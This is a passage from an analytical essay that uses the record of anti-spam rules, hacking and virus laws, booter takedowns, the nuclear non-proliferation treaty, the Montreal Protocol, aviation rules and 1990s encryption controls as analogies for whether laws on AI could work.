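Sender authentication makes it harder for spammers to forge the address in the "From" line. The owner of a domain, such as a bank, publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail and adds a digital signature to each message. The owner can also tell other providers what to do with messages that fail these checks. Authentication identifies the domain that sent a message but doesn't show that the sender is honest, since a spammer can authenticate mail from a domain he bought that morning. It does let providers filter mail based on a domain's past behavior, and it makes it harder for spammers to exploit a bank's good reputation.

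Authentication was largely voluntary until February 2024, when Google and Yahoo began to require it from bulk senders. Google's rules cover anyone who sends more than about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts. These senders must also let people unsubscribe from marketing with one click, honour each request within two days, and keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3 percent.

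Google's rules for bulk senders are stricter than CAN-SPAM, which allows ten business days to honor an unsubscribe request and sets no limit on spam complaints. They are also much easier to enforce. If a sender breaks the rules, Google can reject its mail without identifying the sender or winning a lawsuit, whatever country the sender is in. But a business that Google blocks by mistake has to appeal to Google itself.

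### McColo

Filters act on messages one at a time, but in November 2008 two network companies stopped a large share of the world's spam at once by disconnecting McColo, a hosting firm in San Jose, California. McColo housed the servers that controlled several large botnets. Brian Krebs, a *Washington Post* journalist, had spent months collecting evidence about the firm. Virus Bulletin's *Disconnection of dubious provider sees spam levels plummet* (2008) reports that the two companies, which provided McColo's main connections to the internet, cut it off after Krebs contacted them.

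The hijacked computers were still infected, but they no longer received commands. Spamhaus, which publishes lists of spam sources, saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60 percent. Others reported falls of 5 to 90 percent. Spamhaus suggests that the low figures came from some companies counting only the spam that got past their blocklists. When McColo briefly regained a connection through another network, its botnets started sending spam again.

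The fall in spam sent after the McColo shutdown did not always mean that recipients saw less of it. Clayton's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* confirmed the drop at a medium-sized British internet provider, but found that the shutdown disproportionately affected some improvised methods of detecting spam. Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009) explains that some detection methods worked less well afterwards and that not every recipient noticed the drop.

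The drop in spam after the McColo shutdown didn't last either. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found that spam volume had returned to its earlier level. De Maesschalck (2009), in *Spam levels back to 94 percent of all e-mail*, relayed a newspaper report that by the start of April 2009 spam again made up about the same share of email as before the shutdown. Spammers also seemed to be building botnets with no central servers to disconnect.

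A later shutdown reduced spam for even less time. Spam fell by 38 percent when the Latvian host Real Host went offline in August 2009 but recovered within days, according to Virus Bulletin's *Take-down of rogue ISP sees temporary drop in spam levels* (2009). Spammers had probably learned to keep replacements ready, though two cases with different botnets aren't enough to establish that.

A temporary effect can still be worth having. If spam fell by 60 percent and climbed back steadily over four and a half months, the McColo shutdown prevented about six weeks' worth of spam, at very little cost. No court ordered that shutdown, but the FTC used a lawsuit to shut down another host, Pricewert, in June 2009, so the government could use the law to shut down a host when network companies wouldn't.

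### Why banks were harder to replace

By this time, most spammers advertised on commission for sellers who ran the online shops, took the payments and arranged delivery. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, looked for the part of this business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam in 2010 and bought drugs, imitation luxury products and pirated software from the sites.

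When a customer pays by card, the money goes from the customer's bank, through a network such as Visa, to a bank that accepts payments for the seller. The researchers traced 76 purchases to just 13 of these sellers' banks. They then weighted each seller by the amount of spam that advertised it, and found that three banks handled payments for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. The other services that sellers needed were easier to replace:

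| What the seller needed | Concentration in 2010 | Getting a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One registrar handled almost 40% of spam-advertised domains | Often under $1 each in bulk |
| Web hosting | One company hosted just over 10% of the web servers | Available on demand, from about $30 a month |
| Bank to accept card payments | Three banks handled over 95% | Days or weeks of checks, plus fees |

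The market for domain names was also fairly concentrated, but a spammer who lost a domain could replace it within minutes. A good chokepoint has few suppliers and is slow to replace, and the same test applies to AI chips. Of the thousands of banks, few would knowingly take sellers who advertised through spam as customers. Those that did often held back about 10 percent of a seller's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines, so a seller that lost its account could lose that money too.

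Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse card payments to blacklisted banks. A test purchase could identify a seller's new bank faster than the seller could find another, which would give defenders a rare advantage. They thought the proposal would be politically difficult, but noted that American card issuers already blocked some gambling payments.

### What happened when the accounts closed

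Brand owners soon tried a narrower version of the idea. They bought their own products from suspicious sites and complained to the card network, which identified the seller's bank and told it to act or face fines. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sellers (25 of drugs and 15 of pirated software) through 429 successful orders over about two years. All but a handful of the accounts that drew complaints disappeared within 30 days.

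But sellers often close or change accounts anyway. McCoy and colleagues therefore compared accounts that had gone out of use after a complaint with others that had done so without one:

| Next result at the same seller | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Sale through the same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
| Sale through a different bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
| No further successful purchase | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

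Complaints were very effective at driving sellers away from their banks, but most sellers found another. Purchases stopped only slightly more often after a complaint than without one. But moving was expensive, since a seller could lose more than $1 million in held-back revenue and missed sales while it looked for a new bank. An advertiser for the drug sellers wrote in an online forum that "Visa is burning us with napalm".

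The pirated-software trade suffered most. In late 2011 a large software company began pursuing every seller it could find, and then each replacement account, so any bank that served these sellers could expect complaints. In the comparison above, purchases stopped after 6 of the 16 software accounts that drew complaints and after 8 of the 44 that didn't. Those numbers are too small to prove much, and the sellers' own statements are better evidence. At least one seller announced that it was closing until it could find a new bank, and a participant in an underground forum soon wrote that all the programs selling pirated software had closed.

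That was a slight exaggeration, because two sellers survived by dropping the complaining company's products. The campaign also had some luck, because a Latvian bank that several of the software sellers used was caught in an unrelated banking crisis the same month. McCoy and colleagues tracked payments rather than email, so they don't show how much the campaign reduced spam.

The drug sellers adapted better. Some demanded identity documents to keep out investigators, which also drove away customers. One advertiser reported that only about 10 percent of his orders were going through. Others switched to generic drugs to avoid trademark complaints. In 2010 about 90 percent of the drug payments carried the correct category code, but two years later about 70 percent of the most recent ones were disguised as other purchases, such as groceries.

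Sellers also tried other ways of getting paid, including bank transfers and Bitcoin, without much success. A later case suggests that this was because customers were reluctant to change how they paid. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) studied the leaked records of a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. After the service lost access to PayPal, customers who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin.

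Law contributed more to the pressure on banks than to most of the other measures, but mainly through trademark and drug law rather than anti-spam law. Trademark law gave brand owners standing to complain, and the White House's intellectual property coordinator helped negotiate the agreements under which card networks handled those complaints. Visa's revised rules of June 2011 named unlawful sales of prescription drugs and counterfeit goods as examples of forbidden transactions, and raised the fines for banks that allowed them. The state defined the offence and brought the companies together, and Visa could then punish a bank in Azerbaijan that American courts could not easily reach.

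This arrangement worked only where somebody had both a legal right and a reason to complain. Herbal remedies, for example, were largely unregulated and often copied no brand, so their sellers had much less to fear.

### Spam's share of email now

The security company Kaspersky has classified a little under half of all email as spam in recent years, or less than one spam message for every legitimate one. In 2009, another company reported a share of 94 percent, or almost 16 spam messages for every legitimate one. The companies used different samples, so the size of the fall is uncertain, and nobody has worked out how much of it is due to each measure. Today's share is not far below the one that alarmed Congress in 2003.

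## Laws against computer viruses and hacking

Yampolskiy also named hacking and computer viruses, which resemble dangerous AI more closely than spam does. Viruses and worms are programs that spread by copying themselves, so they can escape the control of whoever released them and cause unintended damage. Governments have had about forty years to write laws against such programs, and researchers have measured the effects of some of those laws.

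### Easy to find, hard to punish

The US Congress passed its main hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, in 1986. Two years later Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the first worm to spread widely across the internet. He seems to have wanted it to spread quietly, but a design mistake made it copy itself far too often, and it slowed or crashed thousands of computers.

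A jury convicted Morris in 1990. He appealed, arguing that he had never meant to cause damage, but lost because the court held that prosecutors only had to prove he meant to enter the computers without authorisation. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of about $10,000. The ruling made it easier to convict people whose experiments go wrong. It would help less against the owner of a program that broke into computers without being told to, because perhaps nobody intended the entry.

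Britain had no hacking offence when two men got into Prince Philip's electronic mailbox in the 1980s. Prosecutors charged them with forgery, and the courts overturned the convictions. Parliament responded with the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which made it a crime to enter a computer or change its contents without authorisation. But the Act didn't clearly cover denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with so much traffic that nobody else can use it. In 2005 a judge dismissed a case against a teenager who had sent his former employer about five million emails. The High Court reversed that decision the next year, and an amendment that took effect in 2008 made clear that such attacks were illegal.

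David Smith released the Melissa virus in March 1999, and American authorities found him in about a week. He acknowledged that it caused more than $80 million in damage. In 2002 a judge fined him $5,000 and sentenced him to 20 months in prison, a term that reflected his help in catching other virus writers.

The ILOVEYOU worm of May 2000 arrived as an email attachment that looked like a love letter, and estimates of the damage ran into the billions. Investigators soon traced it to Onel de Guzman, a student in Manila. But the Philippines had no law against what he had done, and a statute on credit cards and similar devices didn't cover it. The legislature passed one in June that did, but it couldn't apply to acts committed in May, and prosecutors dropped the case in August. Two decades later de Guzman admitted to a journalist that he had written the worm.

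Investigators identified all three of these men, unlike most spammers. What failed in Manila was the statute, and that was fairly easy to fix.

### What the 2001 convention requires

Many countries will extradite a suspect only for an act that is a crime in both countries, a rule called dual criminality. The gap in Philippine law therefore protected de Guzman from prosecution in the United States as well as at home. The Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Budapest in November 2001, was meant to close such gaps.

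In *The Council of Europe Convention on Cybercrime*, the lawyer Michael Vatis divides the treaty into three parts. States must criminalize acts such as entering a computer without permission, damaging data, and seriously hindering a system's operation. They must give their police the power to search computers, obtain communications records and intercept messages when investigating any crime that leaves electronic evidence. They must also help one another by staffing contact points at all hours and preserving data that foreign investigators need.

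The treaty also covers people who make or sell tools designed for these crimes and intend them for criminal use. Intent has to be part of the offence because security staff use similar tools to test their own systems. Banning the discussion of attack methods could backfire. Yue, Wang and Hui (2019), in *See no evil, hear no evil?*, compared posts on a large hacking forum with attacks recorded from 2007 to 2011, and found that a 1 percent increase in posts about denial-of-service attacks was associated with 0.03 to 0.12 percent fewer victims. Posts that mentioned new botnets were associated with more attacks, but the discussion that followed was associated with fewer, perhaps because defenders also read the forum.

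A state can decline to join the convention, or join and opt out of some of its duties by entering a reservation. According to Vatis, 29 countries had ratified the convention by June 2010, and Russia had not signed it. The Philippines was invited to join but didn't until 2018, 18 years after the ILOVEYOU virus.

### Fewer attacks, or attacks somewhere else?

The best evidence on the convention comes from Hui, Kim and Wang (2017), in *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation*. They counted victims of denial-of-service attacks in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. Attackers often put false return addresses on the traffic they send, so the victim's computer replies to strangers, and researchers can count victims by collecting those replies. Twenty-three of the countries enforced the convention at some point in the period, 12 of them with reservations.

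Enforcing the convention reduced attacks by at least 11.8 percent. According to a summary from HKUST, the Hong Kong university where Hui works, the reduction was up to 68.7 percent for countries that enforced it without reservations, and enforcement could have meant 96 fewer victims per country per day. There was no such fall in countries that had reservations about cooperation. One reservation, about preserving stored data for other countries, was associated with more attacks.

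This last result is good reason to think the treaty itself had an effect. If the countries that joined were simply getting better at security, attacks should also have fallen in those that joined with reservations. Forum posts that Hui and colleagues collected fit this explanation too. In them, hackers advised each other to route attacks through countries that don't share records with the victim's police. In 2011, one user was still citing the Philippine worm case to explain why an act has to be illegal in both countries.

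The effect also seems to have grown over time. Converted from logarithms, the estimates imply 19 percent fewer victims in a country's first year of enforcement, 24 percent fewer in the second, 38 percent in the third and 67 percent in the fourth. Only the earliest countries to join had a fourth year of enforcement, so the last figure is weak evidence about the others. By calendar year, enforcement was associated with about 28 percent more victims in 2004, when very few countries had joined, no clear change in 2005, and fewer victims starting in 2006.

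The estimated effect of ratification may partly reflect other policies, because governments choose when to ratify, and one that takes cybercrime seriously enough to do so may also hire more investigators that year. Hui and colleagues controlled for domestic laws and for each country's own trend, but not for every other change. The United States is an awkward case because its Justice Department said the treaty required no new American legislation, so any effect there had to come from cooperation with other countries.

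They also found that attacks rose in countries that didn't enforce the convention. This displacement makes a law look more effective than it is, because researchers measure its effect by comparing countries that enforce it with countries that don't. In an invented example, two groups of countries start with 1,000 attacks each. The convention drives 100 attacks out of the group that enforces it, and 50 of them move to the other group. The enforcing countries now have 14 percent fewer attacks than the others (900 against 1,050), but the world total has fallen by only 2.5 percent. Some of the 11.8 percent may be due to displacement.

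In an earlier paper, *Cyber Attacks*, Wang and Kim (2009) studied where attacks came from instead of whom they hit. Using data on 62 countries from 2003 to 2007, they found that joining the convention cut attacks originating in a country by about 16 to 25 percent. Both also worked on the 2017 study, so this is only partly independent support.

Individual prosecutions look less effective than the treaty. Png, Wang and Wang (2008), in *The Deterrent and Displacement Effects of Information Security Enforcement*, found 192 news reports of arrests, trials and sentences in 15 countries between January 2004 and June 2006. They compared attacks in the week before and after each report with attacks at other times. On average, domestic enforcement made almost no difference, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. Using a second method, which they trusted less, they found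 a 12 percent fall in attacks in the United States, Britain, Italy and Sweden, the countries with most of the convictions.

American enforcement was also associated with a 14 percent increase in attacks from computers in other countries. Png and colleagues think attackers switched to hijacked computers in places where enforcement was weaker. They could do this quickly and without leaving the United States.

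There are three reasons to doubt the figure. The 15-day windows for the 73 American reports add up to more days than the whole study period, so they overlapped and covered much of it. The estimate also halved, to 7 percent, when Png and colleagues left out the days before each report. And they couldn't see who controlled the attacking computers. If the same person attacked the same victims through Korean machines instead of American ones, the law changed his route but didn't reduce the harm or even move it elsewhere.

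### Closing down attacks for hire

Most people who launch denial-of-service attacks today don't need to know how to carry one out, because websites called booters sell attacks by subscription for as little as a few dollars a month. Many customers are teenagers who want to disconnect opponents from online games. Running or using a booter is a crime in many countries.

Police tried arresting the people who ran booters, which are sites that sell denial-of-service attacks, and then closing the sites. *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) compared the results using five years of attack records. Arrests and sentences had little lasting effect, probably because customers moved to a competitor. Closing many sites at once reduced attacks, but not for long. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booters, and *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna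 and colleagues, 2019) found only a temporary drop in attack traffic. One of the booters was soon running again at a new address.

The FBI and the British and Dutch police tried harder in December 2022, when they seized the websites of the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, checked the effect against four separate counts of weekly attacks:

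| Who counted | Before the seizures | After | Clear fall the previous Christmas, without seizures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch (academic decoy servers) | 45,000 | 25,000 | Yes |
| AmpPot (academic decoy servers) | 80,000 | 40,000 | No |
| Netscout (security company), the type of attack booters mostly sell | 100,000 | 70,000 | Yes |
| The booters themselves | 55 million | 45 million | No |

All four counts fell, and Vu and colleagues estimated the drop at 20 to 40 percent worldwide. But it lasted at most about six weeks, and part of it may have been the usual Christmas lull. If attacks fell by 30 percent for six weeks, the seizures prevented about 3.5 percent of a year's attacks. When the police seized another 13 sites in May 2023, all of them came back, typically within two days, and the number of attacks barely changed.

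The seizures did more lasting damage to the businesses. Of the 48 booters closed in December, 23 never returned, and those that did had 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors than before. One operator announced that his illegal income was risky and unsustainable, and others offered their code for sale or looked for programming work. British police also ran fake booters that warned anyone who registered, and hackers began telling each other to stay away. Forum users largely stopped claiming that booters were legal. The number of attacks still recovered, because new sites opened and the two largest booters survived, which together had reported over half of all the attacks.

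From December 2017 to June 2018, the British police bought Google advertisements telling people who searched for booters (services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee) that the attacks were illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, less than any other measure, and at first it seemed to be the best. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months, while those on other countries kept rising.

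It didn't work reliably elsewhere. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, compared six European countries that ran such advertisements with six similar countries that didn't. Five of the seven campaigns had no significant effect. Attacks fell by 36 percent during the Portuguese campaign and rose by 30 percent during one of the two Dutch campaigns in 2021. It's hard to believe that the same sort of advertisement did both. (Google ended the Norwegian campaign early because it thought the police had broken its advertising rules.)

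Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest a reason for the difference. Police were also visiting young suspects at home while the British advertisements were running, and those visits, rather than the advertisements, may have changed the suspects' minds. National advertisements also can't reach foreign customers. In one booter's records, only 48 percent of the attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands.

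### Why the crime still pays

In 2018 the American think tank Third Way estimated that about three in 1,000 reported cyber incidents led to an arrest. At those odds, a penalty has to be more than 333 times the gain to make an offence unprofitable on average. If each offence carries the same independent risk, someone who commits 100 has a 26 percent chance of being arrested at least once. One forum user explained the low odds much as Stigler might have, writing that investigating a crime in another country costs tens of thousands, so nobody bothers over a few hundred dollars, but the police will come quickly for someone who steals a few million.

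Hackers may still avoid trial under these laws if they live in a country that won't extradite them. American prosecutors have charged a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, with running LockBit, a ransomware operation that encrypted victims' files and demanded payment to restore them. Prosecutors allege he made at least $100 million. The State Department has offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest, but Russia doesn't extradite its own citizens.

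Some groups attack for political reasons and face even less pressure at home. In July 2025, police in several countries disrupted one of them in Operation Eastwood: NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that floods the websites of governments supporting Ukraine with traffic. *Estimating the Societal Cost of DDoS Attacks* (Álvarez, 2025) warns against treating such campaigns as nuisances, because they put pressure on a whole country without doing enough damage to provoke a serious response. *What the Recent DDoSIA Campaigns in Denmark Tell Us*, a post by the Danish security firm CSIS, links repeated attacks on Denmark and Greenland to the network around the same group and predicts more.

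Ransomware victims still paid about $814 million in 2024, according to an early 2025 estimate by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. This was 35 percent less than the record $1.25 billion of 2023, a fall the company attributed partly to police action against LockBit and similar groups. But ransomware does more harm than the payments show. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that one attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 cost the British economy £1.9 billion, more than twice Chainalysis's estimate of ransom payments worldwide in 2024.

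The United Nations has adopted a broader treaty, the Convention against Cybercrime, that might eventually reduce the number of safe places for cybercriminals. The Star's *Beefing up cross-border cyber combat* (2025) previewed the signing ceremony in Hanoi on 25 and 26 October 2025, and 65 countries signed on the first day. The treaty comes into force only 90 days after 40 countries have ratified it. The Budapest convention needed only five ratifications and still took more than two and a half years to come into force, so the new one may take a long time.

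Russia proposed the UN convention, and human rights groups fear that authoritarian governments will use its powers to pursue critics abroad. A government that protects hackers for political reasons is also unlikely to hand them over just because it has signed the convention. Hui and colleagues found no benefit where states had reservations about cooperation, and a state that signs without intending to help in effect has reservations about all cooperation.

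### Duties on manufacturers

All the laws discussed so far punish attackers. Legislators have recently started to regulate the companies that make vulnerable products. These companies are easier to find than attackers, and they want to keep selling their products.

The Mirai botnet of 2016 shows that arresting a program's authors doesn't stop others from using it. Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices by trying about 60 factory-set usernames and passwords that the owners had never changed. The FBI caught the three young Americans behind it, who pleaded guilty and received probation after helping with other cases. But one of them had already published the code, so other people went on using it. Punishing the developer of an open-weight model likewise wouldn't recall the model. If fewer devices had kept their factory-set passwords, every copy of Mirai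 would have had fewer devices to infect.

Since April 2024 the United Kingdom has banned such passwords on new consumer devices that connect to the internet. Manufacturers must also publish a contact for reporting security flaws and state how long they will provide updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers software as well as devices. Manufacturers must assess security risks during design, sell products without known exploitable flaws, and normally supply security updates for at least five years. From 11 September 2026, the Act requires them to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

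These are advance rules, and they partly solve the problem of borders. A camera maker in Shenzhen may have no presence in Europe, but it can't lawfully sell there unless it complies, and an importer or shop under a European court's jurisdiction shares the responsibility. A manufacturer has less to gain from evasion than a ransomware gang does, because a decent password system costs much less than losing the European market.

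It is too early to tell how much these rules will help. The British ones apply only to new products, and people keep old cameras and routers for years. A fair test would compare how often attackers take over devices made before and after the rules, both in countries that have them and in countries that don't. Manufacturers may well sell the same safer model everywhere, which would also protect buyers in countries without the rules but would make the effect harder to measure.

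### Did these laws perform poorly?

The laws against hacking and viruses have had real effects. Morris and Smith were convicted under them, 23 large booters closed for good, and people on hacking forums spent a lot of time working out which governments to fear. The Budapest convention probably comes closest to being only for show in countries that joined with reservations about helping others.

Yampolskiy's claim about whether these laws reduced harm is too strong. The best study of the convention found at least 11.8 percent fewer attacks where states enforced it, and far fewer where they enforced it without reservations. Police operations also reduced harm, though only briefly. Nobody has measured the most important effect, the number of people who never tried hacking because it was a crime. All of these studies measure the effect of a little more enforcement when hacking is already illegal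 nearly everywhere.

Under these laws, the harm from viruses and hacking has mostly stayed tolerable, in the sense that people bank and shop online despite it. As with spam, much of the credit belongs to private defences, such as software updates, backups and companies that absorb floods of traffic. The harm is less tolerable than that from spam, however, because attacks have stopped a carmaker's production lines.

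The laws failed almost at once if the standard is that not even one incident may occur, since the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act was already two years old when Morris released his worm. Yampolskiy thinks the control of superintelligence has to meet that standard, and the history fully supports him if it does. But these laws punished people after the event, the odds of arrest were low, and some offenders were in countries that wouldn't extradite them. The rules for manufacturers are a closer match for laws on frontier AI developers, but most of them are too new to have a record.

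## Nuclear material, ozone-depleting chemicals, aircraft and encryption

A sceptic would pick spam and hacking as examples. People who think AI law can work tend to start with nuclear weapons and sometimes add the ozone layer or air travel. Sceptics can answer with the American attempt to control encryption in the 1990s.

### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them when he spoke and nine have them now, although dozens have the money and skills to build them, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

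The main instrument is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and open their nuclear facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The controls focus on enriched uranium and plutonium, because a bomb needs one or the other and both are hard to make. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, explains that governments rely less on secrecy because a leaked nuclear secret can't be taken back and a determined country can repeat the research anyway.

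Kennedy's forecast is a poor measure of what the treaty achieved, since a forecast can be wrong for reasons unrelated to law. For example, a former US Air Force secretary told a conference that Sweden and Switzerland gave up on the bomb early because of the cost, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Comparing members with non-members is also misleading, because a country that never wanted a bomb loses nothing by joining.

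CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 statistical studies, of which six found that NPT membership was associated with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no clear link. It rates a 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu as the best attempt so far. They matched members with non-members that seemed about equally likely to join, and estimated that a member had a 1.14 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65 percent for a non-member. If those chances stayed the same and each year were independent, about 11 percent of members and 50 percent of non-members would pursue nuclear weapons within a decade.

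The gap may be too large, because governments that want a bomb hide it and no statistical model can fully account for hidden intentions. But the treaty can have an effect even if many members joined because they had no interest in weapons. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) argue in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can restrain reluctant governments while also attracting those already willing to comply.

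Iraq was a member when it ran a secret weapons programme. Inspectors then mostly checked whether a country's declarations were accurate, and Iraq didn't declare everything. The 1991 Gulf War, fought over Kuwait, stopped the programme. CSIS reports that coalition forces afterwards found it had about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms as enough for a bomb. Experts later concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from a test.

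The IAEA then also began looking for undeclared sites. An additional agreement, approved in 1997 and since concluded by 133 countries, strengthened its inspections. The inspections still don't reliably detect hidden sites, and the agency largely missed the Syrian facility that Israel bombed in 2007.

North Korea was a different kind of failure, because inspections had helped to expose its cheating. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. A member can leave with three months' notice, and the NPT has no enforcement mechanism of its own, so other governments have to supply the sanctions or the threat of force. (The draft AI treaty described earlier would make a departing country give up or disable its large chip clusters first.)

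Even so, no country has built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. The record on disarmament is much worse. The nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, and New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The NPT's members have now failed to agree at three review conferences in a row, and Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the latest deadlock to Iran.

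### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to phase out production on a timetable. Later amendments tightened the timetable, requiring all CFC production to end by 2010. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the agreement, and from the early 1990s rich members helped poor ones pay for the phase-out.

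A fairly small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, with DuPont alone making about a quarter, and they could also sell the replacements. Governments had an easier task than if they had tried to abolish refrigeration, because people could keep their refrigerators and the companies could keep their business. But many of the replacements are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to cut those too.

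Ozone-depleting chlorine in the atmosphere has fallen by about 15 percent since 1994, according to a fact sheet from NOAA (2021), the US agency that monitors the oceans and atmosphere. The agency expects the ozone layer to recover by the middle or end of this century if the decline continues.

Then somebody cheated. Countries reported that production had stopped by 2010, so the concentration of one of these gases, CFC-11, should have started falling faster. By 2013 it was falling more slowly. Scientists measured it at 13 remote sites around the world, and because they know roughly how long the gas lasts in the air, they could calculate how much was still being added:

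| Period | World emissions of CFC-11 (thousand tonnes a year) | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 | 7 |
| 2014–2017 | 70 | 15 |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

The world totals each have a margin of error of about 10,000 tonnes. A rise in the total doesn't show where the gas came from, so researchers used measurements from two stations in East Asia that were sometimes downwind of the source. They combined these with wind records to trace where polluted air had been. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) identified the provinces of Shandong and Hebei as the main sources. Emissions of two other chemicals associated with making CFC-11 changed in a similar way, which suggested new production rather than leaks from old refrigerators.

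After the first findings appeared in 2018, the treaty's members demanded action and China announced new inspections, according to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*. Emissions dropped within about a year. CFC-11 escapes into air that anyone can sample, which helped a great deal because scientists could detect the violation without China's permission or honest reports from the factories.

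However, the rise was not disclosed until about five years after it began, and gaps in the monitoring network left researchers unable to locate the sources of the rest of the increase. The gas had probably gone into insulating foam, which will keep leaking it for years. NOAA estimates that between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes were added to the world's stock in foam and other products. The effect on the ozone layer should be small, since the extra chlorine should come to less than 2.5 percent of the total.

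The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported in 2018 that Chinese foam makers preferred CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. A substitute removes much of the reason to cheat, but some remains as long as the banned product costs less.

### Aircraft

Aviation has some of the strictest advance rules of any industry. A manufacturer must show that a new design meets detailed technical standards before an airline can carry passengers in it, and the authorities license airlines, pilots and mechanics.

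The system depends just as much on what happens after a crash. An international convention requires the country where a serious accident happens to investigate it, to prevent another one rather than to assign blame. If the investigators find a fault in the design, regulators can order every airline to fix it or stop flying the aircraft. Many of today's standards exist because people died in aircraft that met the old ones. Dean Ball could fairly cite this history to support his view that standards should follow experience.

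Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying in an accident or attack on a commercial flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 per passenger boarding in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement. Regulation wasn't the only cause, because engines, radar and flight simulators improved too, and airlines don't want to frighten their customers. But some of those improvements spread faster because regulators made them compulsory.

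The Boeing 737 MAX shows how advance approval can fail. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that it was pointing too steeply upwards. Because the software relied on one sensor at a time, a faulty reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly. This led to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 that killed 346 people.

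The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees. Regulators have done this for decades, partly because the manufacturer's engineers know the design best and the agency could never hire enough engineers to do the work itself. But Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and it later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training the aircraft required. The aircraft's pilot manuals didn't mention MCAS.

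The FAA's response to the first crash was also too weak. It reminded pilots how to handle the problem but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In an internal analysis that December, the FAA estimated that without a fix there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, and it stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, most of it to compensate airlines.

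The advance rules failed where the company was in effect approving its own work, and the after-the-fact part of the system did not act in time to prevent another crash. Air travel remained extremely safe by historical standards, but that offers little reassurance when the first approval has to be right.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, it was almost entirely a government activity in the United States. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, and companies began to need it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that it would no longer be able to read them. Vermeer writes that the NSA tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding the research.

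The government then relied on export controls. It classified encryption products as munitions, so companies needed permission to sell them abroad, and for much of the 1990s they usually got it only for weak versions. These were typically limited to 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion (2^40) possible values. In 1997 a graduate student used a network of ordinary computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Customers in the United States could use 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values.

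Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991. Somebody put it on the internet, and copies soon turned up abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then the investigation could no longer affect who had the program. Supporters also found that the export rules didn't cover printed books, so they published the code of a later version on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

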